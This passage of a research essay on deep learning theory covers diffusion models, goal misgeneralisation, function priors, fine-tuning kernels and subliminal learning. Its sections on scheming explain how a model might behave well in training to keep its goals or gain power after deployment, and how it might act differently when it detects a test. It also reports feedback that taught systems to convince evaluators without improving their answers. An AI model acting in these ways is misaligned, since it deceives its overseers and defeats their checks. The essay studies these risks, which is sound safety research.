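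The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. By the later stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the image regardless of how many have already formed in distant parts. Unlike most of the theories in earlier sections, which predict averages, this one predicts individual outputs, including some that look nothing like any training image.

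The agreement is weaker for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. For one such model trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training images. The UNet trained on faces also broke equivariance. Its estimates can draw on the whole image, so they can depend on each pixel's position. The formula with locality alone described it better.

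### Where the constraints come from

The theory takes the patch size from trained networks, and researchers disagree about what determines it. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues trace the patch size to correlations between pixels in the training images. They found similar locality in the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, and used this finding to build a formula that matches trained models more closely than earlier formulas do.

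Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither the data nor locality is enough to explain the results. They trained variants of a UNet on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. With the usual three pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, the UNet generated new faces. With four, it mostly copied training images, and with two, it produced badly distorted faces. Using fewer channels blurred the images, even though each pixel could still draw on as large an area.

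Kamb and Ganguli's theory still agrees with the networks they tested, but these experiments show that one can't identify the right constraint from an architecture diagram. The sensitivity may also depend on the amount of data, since 1,000 photographs is a small training set. Simon and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which quite different diffusion architectures produced nearly identical images from the same noise.

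The approach also works for some other constraints. Levine and Weiss proved that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser generates a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data, regardless of the data's other statistical properties.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to models that generate discrete tokens. In its formula for models whose noise swaps tokens at random, each mismatch between a noisy patch and a training patch divides the training patch's weight by a fixed factor. On CIFAR-10 images reduced to eight possible token values, the formula and the network agreed on the most likely token 92% of the time for patches 3 tokens wide, but 82% for patches 7 wide. There are 134 million possible patches of the smaller size and about $10^{44}$ of the larger, while the 5,000 training images contain about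 five million patches of either size. Close matches are therefore rarer for the larger patches, and the network fills the gaps in a way the formula doesn't capture. For models whose noise hides tokens instead, Bechara and colleagues had to fit an extra parameter to the trained network.

Using the formula also requires comparing each noisy patch with the entire training set. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) looks for a simpler theory in which a few parameters replace the data, which is also the aim of renormalisation. Applying the approach to language models would require a different constraint, because attention removes locality.

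### Chan's objections

Lawrence Chan, who works on AI safety, was unconvinced by the case for learning mechanics and objected in *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026) that the field has mostly explained facts people already knew. This is true of much of the work, including most explanations of double descent and grokking. But Cagnetta and colleagues calculated a scaling exponent from statistics of text, and Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts images nobody has seen before.

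Chan also saw little practical benefit. µP is the main exception, and engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a toy model. Simon and colleagues answer that local theories are already useful and will become more so. Chan replied to a commenter that toy models of superposition, which use much simpler mathematics, have arguably achieved more than all of deep learning theory, since at least one leading AI company uses tools derived from them. Chan's argument about practical value is the stronger one so far.

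The most important objection for safety is that learning mechanics doesn't try to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning, interpretability as its biology and the study of models' behaviour as its psychology, and expect to need all three. The division is not absolute, since theorists have derived the cosine waves that networks use for modular addition. However, they started with complete knowledge of the task's structure, which an auditor of a language model wouldn't have.

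A few days later Chan partly relented, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. Chan had thought of Tensor Programs as one brilliant person's achievement, but now saw it as part of a tradition whose results built on one another and whose predictions held up in practice. Chan still thought it was far from established that a theory could explain why trained networks generalise, why some architectures work or which features networks learn. Chan also thought the mean-field results left open the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter.

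### Will AI do this work itself?

Another objection is that AI will understand neural networks before people do, so there is little point in building a theory now. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight of AI will need a theory people can understand. Chan found this the weakest of their replies, mainly because of the disagreement about how useful current theory is.

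The second part of the reply looks weaker now that AI systems can prove long-standing conjectures in mathematics. Deep learning theory has many precise conjectures that should suit the same methods, such as the general formula for leap complexity and the claim that alternating gradient flows become exact beyond diagonal networks.

Other problems don't yet have a precise statement to prove. Researchers haven't agreed on what a feature is, or which statistics of text a theory should use. AI may well help here too, since experiments on small networks need little compute and AI agents can run them. Researchers who expect this help soon have more reason to spend time stating problems clearly and designing decisive experiments than working through long derivations.

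The argument from oversight is stronger. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm that a particular network is wide enough, or its training close enough to Bayesian, to satisfy them. Anyone who relies on the theorem to judge whether an AI system is safe must measure the network to check these conditions, and must understand the theory well enough to know what to measure.

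## Predicting which of several solutions a network learns

In the earlier example of cows photographed on grass, the task is underspecified, so we can't tell from a correct prediction of test error whether the network detects cows or grass. A few exceptions in the data hardly change this. Suppose one photograph in 100,000 shows a cow away from grass. A test set of 10,000 photographs then has about a 10% chance of including such a photograph, and a mistake on it would add 0.01 percentage points to the measured error.

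### The coin at the end of the level

The best known example of training selecting the wrong solution comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by making actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

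In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The agent did not bump into walls, as it would have if it had merely been confused.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so a fair test needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time. The standard agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

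Both "run right" and "go to the wall" fitted the training levels. To tell which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall, and it carried on to the right all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chose the agent's moves.

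Varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins wherever they were placed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to explain one way AI systems could acquire goals their developers did not intend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general lemma: if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in other environments. Whether training produces such an agent depends on the inductive bias.

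### How rare the corrective examples can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets that are almost ambiguous, because few levels distinguish the true goal from a substitute. Suppose these levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute then loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can produce an agent with either goal.

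Experiments with a simulated mouse in small mazes measured what share of training levels must separate the intended goal from a substitute for the mouse to learn the intended one. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A more complex task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. When the substitute goal was reaching a dish that usually held the cheese, it was enough for 1% of the levels to have the cheese away from the dish.

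Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the method picks more such levels. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralise on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, all the regret-based methods solved the corner task when 1% of levels were distinguishing ones. The strongest combination worked in all three tasks at every non-zero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it needed an exact calculation of the best possible reward. When that reward was estimated from play instead, the same level-selection method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task.

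The remedy requires that someone can generate levels in which the solutions behave differently, and can reward the right behaviour in them. It changes the data so that the inductive bias matters less, but it doesn't predict the bias.

### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict which of several solutions a network learns. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of the agents again with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had never rewarded a choice between the two objects in most of these pairs, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object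 predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

In their model, each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum over its features. The agent chooses object A over B with odds of $e^{v_A-v_B}$. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal's total value reaches a fixed level $1/\tau$. In the simplest version, each of the goal's features gets a share of the increase that depends on its salience $s_i$:

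$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\left(\frac1\tau - v_{\text{goal}}\right)$$

The table shows an example in which shapes have salience 2, colours have salience 1, and $1/\tau=5$.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 |

After both stages, the agent would still choose a blue cross over a blue ring 69% of the time, although its latest goal was a ring. Red, which both goals share, has become more valuable, so the ring has less value left to gain. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents: values persisted from the first stage, repeated features gained value, and existing values limited the growth of new ones.

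The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents in the larger dataset, and each agent has 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains little of the variation. Brown and Young used one architecture, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent.

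The saliences come from earlier agents of the same kind and may not transfer. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A deeper theory would derive such preferences from the architecture.

### Counting weight settings

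One candidate predictor is the function prior, which gives each function $f$ a probability $P(f)$ equal to the share of random weight settings that compute it. In the first section's crude picture of the posterior, conditioning on the training data doesn't change the relative probabilities of the functions that fit the data. So if training follows the posterior, the function prior predicts which of these functions the network is likely to learn.

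Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \;\le\; 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. With $a=1$, ten more bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of about a thousand.

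The bound holds because a frequent function must have a short program, as long as the architecture is simple to describe. If a function turns up once in $2^{20}$ draws, we can rank the functions by frequency and identify this one with a code of about 20 bits. A program containing that code and a description of the architecture can then reconstruct the function.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, which can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$. In samples of up to ten billion draws, the probability of the $r$-th most common function was close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, so the most common one appeared in about 1% of draws. All the high-probability functions were simple. The network generalised poorly when the target function was complex,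 as expected from a bias towards simple functions.

The bound only limits the probability of complex functions. It doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common, or that a given architecture is biased at all, which is why the sampling experiments are needed.

### Does gradient descent follow the count?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the function prior with training. They used SGD to train a million networks on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones, and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images, which can be labelled in about $10^{30}$ ways. They also drew a million labellings from the Bayesian posterior, using the Gaussian process approximation for wide networks.

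The two methods mostly found the same few labellings. Labellings found by both made up 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones, and the two methods' probabilities for each labelling were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Other optimisers, architectures and datasets gave similar correlations.

Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the tangent kernel theory, whose average test error of 1.69% lies between the other two. About a third of the SGD runs produced labellings that never appeared in ten million of these samples, so the theory is a worse model of SGD than its test error alone would suggest.

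Later experiments gave conflicting results on how much the optimiser contributes to generalisation. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit its training set, and these networks generalised worse than ones trained with SGD. The method is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. In 2026, Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes of solutions on larger datasets and found that typical solutions with low training loss often generalised as well as those found by SGD, or better.

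Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that dataset size explains the difference. They used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk through the weights designed to avoid combinations it had already visited often. Across three architectures and two image datasets, SGD's advantage over the typical weight setting that fits the training set perfectly generally shrank as the training set grew.

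This supports the function prior as a first approximation to training when data is plentiful, but the evidence comes mostly from familiar inputs. Mingard and colleagues defined a function by its labels on ordinary test images, and Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy on such images. Training on more photographs of cows on grass constrains how a network treats grassy scenes but not beaches, so the optimiser's own bias might still matter for beach scenes, as it does with small datasets.

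### Program length or circuit size

Predicting with the function prior without sampling requires knowing which kind of simplicity it favours. Candidates include program length and circuit size, the smallest number of elementary operations, such as AND and OR gates, that can compute the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability correlated with several measures of simplicity, including how well its table of outputs compresses and the size of the smallest logical expression for it. They left open which measure is best, and the measures also correlate with one another.

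The two candidates, program length and circuit size, differ greatly for functions that are quick to describe but slow to compute. A short program can scramble a 200-bit number by applying one rule a million times. A circuit for the same procedure needs a million copies of the rule, unless there is a shortcut. A small circuit can't require a similarly outsized program, because a program can simply list the circuit's gates. For a circuit of 1,000 gates, that program is roughly 20,000 bits long.

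Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, expected fully connected networks to favour small Boolean circuits, "or something very close to that", and thought that confirming this would make it easier to reason about out-of-distribution behaviour. Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests a similar bias, but starts from Solomonoff's preference for short programs. It defines a program as a combination of small pieces that each take only a few inputs, which for binary values is a Boolean circuit. Daniel Murfet replied to Skalse that program length is an absolute property of a function, while the local learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a particular network.

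For a network that processes its input in a fixed number of layers, circuit size seems a better predictor than description length of which solution it learns, since every step of the computation needs its own neurons. The evidence so far doesn't settle which predicts better, and the answer affects the arguments about scheming below, because a scheming model might be short to describe but need extra computation.

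### The simple but misaligned solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free-energy formula of singular learning theory to argue that training can prefer the wrong solution even when the data is not ambiguous. They imagine training data that amounts to a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, for which aligned behaviour is the single best solution. Following all of it requires many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that gets most cases right could be much simpler. If the aligned solution has a learning coefficient higher by $\Delta\lambda$, and the shortcut has a loss higher by $\Delta\ell$, the posterior favours the shortcut as long as

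$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

Suppose $\Delta\lambda$ is 1,000 and each example that the shortcut gets wrong adds 5 to the loss.

| Share of examples the shortcut gets wrong | $\Delta\ell$ | Examples before the aligned solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 35 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000005 | 4.4 billion |
| None | 0 | Never |

The last row is the coin agent's situation. The others extend it to data that does contain corrections, but too few.

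The argument needs several premises, and the evidence for them varies.

**The shortcut is simpler.** This is plausible if a network has to learn human values from scratch. It is less clear for a language model that has already learned a lot about them from text, because it might only need to connect that knowledge to its behaviour. The simpler solution can also be the one that generalises more widely. In the regression experiment by Carroll and colleagues, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite in support, the simple solution worked on new tasks, while the complex one memorised the training tasks.

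Real feedback contains mistakes, so the aligned solution may not have the lowest loss, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers better. More feedback of that kind would strengthen the wrong behaviour.

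The remaining terms of the formula cancel. In the earlier polygon experiment, they moved the switch by about a third. Nobody has estimated them for anything like a language model.

**SGD follows the posterior, with training time in place of $n$.** Carroll and colleagues' transformers moved from the simple solution to the complex one in the expected order, but the small network in the polygon experiment never switched from pentagon to hexagon under SGD. Mingard and colleagues' results support a link between SGD and the posterior, but only at the end of training and on familiar inputs.

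A large enough dataset would solve the problem unless training stops before the switch or cannot leave the shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that pruning and similar methods for shrinking a trained network give up some accuracy for simplicity, so they might undo the switch.

The argument therefore identifies a way training could go wrong, but we can't use it to estimate the probability without knowing $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta\ell$. No one has measured either for an aligned and a misaligned version of the same model.

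### Counting arguments about scheming

A scheming model behaves well in training because this serves some other goal, for example by helping the model avoid changes to that goal or gain power after deployment. Its outputs on the training data could be identical to an aligned model's. Some researchers have tried to estimate how likely training is to produce a schemer by comparing how many schemers and non-schemers fit the data.

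In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared three models that all do well in training. The first has the intended goal built into its weights. The second has learned to look up what its developers want, using its knowledge of the world. The third has some unrelated long-term goal and works out that good behaviour in training will further it. The first model has to encode a complicated goal, and the second has to encode an instruction that refers to exactly the right thing. The third can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Hubinger concluded that if training mainly favours simplicity, it favours this third, deceptive model. A bias towards fast computation would count against that model, because it has to do extra reasoning before it acts.

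The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two versions of the counting argument in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. In the strict version, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas schemers can have a wide range of goals, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably select one. Carlsmith put more weight on a "hazy" version. In this version, there seem to be many ways to be a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a good reason training would avoid it. Taking other arguments into account too, Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model capable of scheming would become a schemer if developers trained it with standard methods.

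Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, most ways of labelling the 100 test images give close to 50 errors and only about one in $10^{25}$ gives three or fewer, yet the trained networks averaged about two. Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything. If a goal is just a description of patterns in behaviour, there is no list of goals to count. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

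Hubinger replied that the argument should count programs or weight settings, not functions. Few of these implement functions that overfit, because such functions are complex, so the argument then correctly predicts that networks generalise.

This reply answers the comparison with overfitting, but anyone making the argument must now show that schemers with all their possible goals together occupy more of the space of weights than aligned models do, not just that schemers can have many different goals. The table makes this comparison for an invented case with one aligned goal and about a million ($2^{20}$) goals that would lead to scheming. Each extra bit a model needs halves its share of the weight settings. Specifying any one goal takes 20 bits unless stated otherwise.

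| What one counts | Aligned | Scheming | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, all equally likely | 1 | $2^{20}$ | A million to one for scheming |
| Weight settings, if scheming takes 10 extra bits | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-10}$ | 1,000 to one for scheming |
| Weight settings, if scheming takes 30 extra bits | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-30}$ | 1,000 to one for the aligned model |
| Weight settings, if scheming takes 10 extra bits and the aligned goal only 5 | $2^{-5}$ | $2^{-10}$ | 32 to one for the aligned model |

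The second and third rows differ only in the number of bits needed to specify the machinery for scheming, which would include a model of the training process and a policy of playing along. An advanced model may need most of that knowledge anyway, in which case the machinery would add few bits. In the last row, the model already has a concept of what its developers want, and training has made that concept easy to use. If circuit size is the right measure, the extra reasoning a schemer does on each input also counts against it. All these numbers are guesses, and changing them by a few tens of bits, which is very little in a network with billions of weights, reverses the conclusion.

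Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals equally is unjustified. The toy experiments support them, since Brown and Young's agents pursued objects that resembled their training goals rather than random ones. But Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting doesn't support a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. An inductive bias that eliminates functions with high test error doesn't favour an aligned model over a schemer if both have low test error. The hazy version of the counting argument is still a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it gives no way to choose between probabilities of 1% and 50%.

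### Measurements that would help

A first step would be to repeat Mingard and colleagues' comparison with test images on which two solutions disagree, such as objects that match the training class in colour but not in shape. One could sample some networks from the posterior, train others with SGD, and check whether each solution appears at the same rate in both groups. This is feasible for small networks and would show whether the function prior predicts out-of-distribution behaviour or only test error.

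If training time plays the role of $n$, the simple-but-misaligned argument also implies that, for a given $\Delta\lambda$, the share of corrective examples needed to rule out the shortcut should be almost inversely proportional to the length of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in the task with the dish, extending ordinary training substantially made it only slightly more robust. This is evidence against the simplest form of the argument, but it is weak because in reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour affects its data. A cleaner test would use supervised learning, measure the learning coefficients of both solutions separately, and predict the required share of corrective examples before training.

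For scheming, researchers could train one model to scheme and another to be aligned, with the same architecture and equal training loss, and estimate the volume of weights around each. That would replace one of the guesses in the table, but only for the particular schemer they had built. They would still need to know how many other kinds there are and whether ordinary training can reach them. The prediction would also be hard to check, because a schemer that detects a test would behave like an aligned model. Researchers would need to use situations that the model does not identify as tests, or find its goal from its internal activity.

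## Predicting how far the effects of fine-tuning spread

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for example to stop a language model from helping with crimes. Developers can train on only a tiny share of the situations in which a model will be used, so they need to know how far the effects will spread to the rest. Existing theory suits this problem better than most, because a pretrained model already works fairly well and its weights usually change only slightly.

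### From one prompt to another

Suppose a model takes one small gradient step on a training prompt $x_u$ with the right answer $y_u$. Its output on any other prompt $x_o$ then changes by about

$$\Delta f(x_o) \approx -\eta\,K(x_o,x_u)\,\big(f(x_u)-y_u\big)$$

Here $K$ is the neural tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. If $K$ between the two prompts is a tenth of $K$ between the training prompt and itself, a step that raises the output on the training prompt by 0.5 raises the output on the other prompt by about 0.05.

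A language model produces a score for every possible token, so $K$ becomes a matrix. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the change in the log-probabilities $\log\pi$ as

$$\Delta\log\pi(x_o) \approx -\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u)$$

$G$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the right answer, and $K$ determines how much of the correction reaches the other prompt. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, accounting for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1.

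These formulas cover a single step. If $K$ also stays fixed throughout fine-tuning, the steps add up to kernel regression, whose result can be calculated without fine-tuning the model. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 text classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. They turned each task into a blank to fill, such as choosing between "great" and "terrible" after a film review. The table shows accuracy with 64 training examples per class.

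| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

By their count, the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks about as well as fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also looked close to linear on eight of these, but their test for this was lenient because the linearised model had to achieve only half of fine-tuning's improvement.

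The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Without the fill-in-the-blank prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points. In theory, if a very wide pretrained model can already answer correctly from the prompt, little error remains and the weights hardly need to move. The kernel approximates fine-tuning well when the weights move little. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which doesn't indicate that the task is to classify the question.

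Fine-tuning is not automatically close to linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, make it closer to linear by adding a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. Their bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to $1/\lambda$ with it. Too strong a penalty prevents the model from learning the task. Even with the penalty, their bound on the gap between the model and its linearisation grows with time, so the guarantee is most useful for short runs.

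### Answers that rise and fall together

Ren and Sutherland make the weaker assumption that the prompts which influence each other most at the start continue to do so, even if the kernel changes. This is enough for qualitative predictions, which they tested on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

When they fine-tuned a model on many questions and answers, the right answer to one question also became more probable as an answer to the others. They suggest this contributes to hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods, because the model may answer one question with material from another.

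Ren and Sutherland also explained why long training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can make even the preferred answers less probable. DPO trains on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and training pushes down the third. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores changes the probabilities to 90%, 9% and 1%. The second answer also becomes less probable, although training didn't target it, because most of the increase in scores goes to the answer that was already most probable. They call this the squeezing effect and proved that it occurs in simple classifiers. In their DPO experiments, the log-probability of the model's most probable response rose from −113 to −63 while those of the other responses fell.

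The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable. This suggested that fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO could reduce it. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's responses above the usual method's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did so in 60%.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

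In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output doesn't mention the trait. They named this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When the model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The trait mostly failed to pass between models with different starting weights.

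They proved a theorem that explains this. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's weights after training. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the outputs on the student's training inputs, the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight.

1. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$.
2. The student minimises half the squared difference, so its first gradient step moves its weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$.
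3. The product of this step with the teacher's movement is

$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher, whether the inputs are numbers, code or noise. If the teacher was trained with one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

In an example with two weights and one output, let $J=(1,1)$ and $\Delta=(3,-1)$. The teacher's output is higher by 2, so the student moves in the direction $(2,2)$. The dot product of this direction with $\Delta$ is $6-2=4$, which is positive, as the theorem guarantees. But the second weight has moved away from the teacher's value, so a trait that depends only on that weight would become less like the teacher's. The theorem guarantees only that the student moves towards the teacher overall, not that any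 particular trait does.

The result also covers only the student's first training step, when student and teacher start from the same weights and the teacher has not moved far from them. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a teacher that moves further gives a clearer signal, but the student may then recover a smaller share of the change. Strictly speaking, Cloud and colleagues' owl-loving teacher doesn't satisfy these assumptions, because its preference came from a prompt and its weights never changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) treats such a prompt as equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. It finds that the gradients from training on the teacher's numbers point weakly in the direction of that vector.

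The theorem fits best in a small image experiment that Cloud and colleagues also designed. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits, but its network also has some extra outputs that no one trains. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to match the extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies real digits far better than chance, though it has never seen a digit or a label. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain this with a kernel that links the extra outputs to the digit scores through the layers they share. For a single step, the change in the student's digit scores is

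$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\,MM^\top\,(-\nabla_z\ell)$$

where $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate, $-\nabla_z\ell$ points towards the right label, and $M$ describes the link. A matrix of the form $MM^\top$ cannot reverse a direction, so the student moves towards the right label or not at all. The rank of $M$ is at most the number of extra outputs, so having too few of them limits what can pass through. Li and colleagues confirmed this limit, and found that transfer in this experiment required shared starting weights. Over many steps the simple form breaks down, though *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes the result to gradients that stay aligned throughout training.

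### Where the theorem fits poorly

Language models are a harder case. Most of the experiments with open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory and compute by freezing each weight matrix and learning a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The rank, which is the inner dimension of that product, limits how complex the correction can be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model with a preference for wolves and varied the rank for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Without fine-tuning, 8.9% of the Qwen model's answers named a wolf.

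| Rank of the correction | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming a wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. At rank 32, removing the model's standard opening instructions ("You are Qwen…") from the prompts about animals also nearly eliminated it. The student had seen those instructions with every list of numbers. This loosely fits the kernel formula, since prompts that share text should have more similar gradients.

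The dependence on rank is harder to explain. Malladi and colleagues proved that when fine-tuning with SGD is close to linear, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. The two should then spread a trait equally well. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and none with plain SGD even when the training loss was about as low. The theorem assumes gradient descent on all the weights, so the effect is weakest in the setting closest to the theorem's assumptions.

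But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning and plain SGD in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, after the learning rate was raised a lot. The paper also tests whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. The table counts runs in which the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely bring the share of such runs above 5%.

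| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

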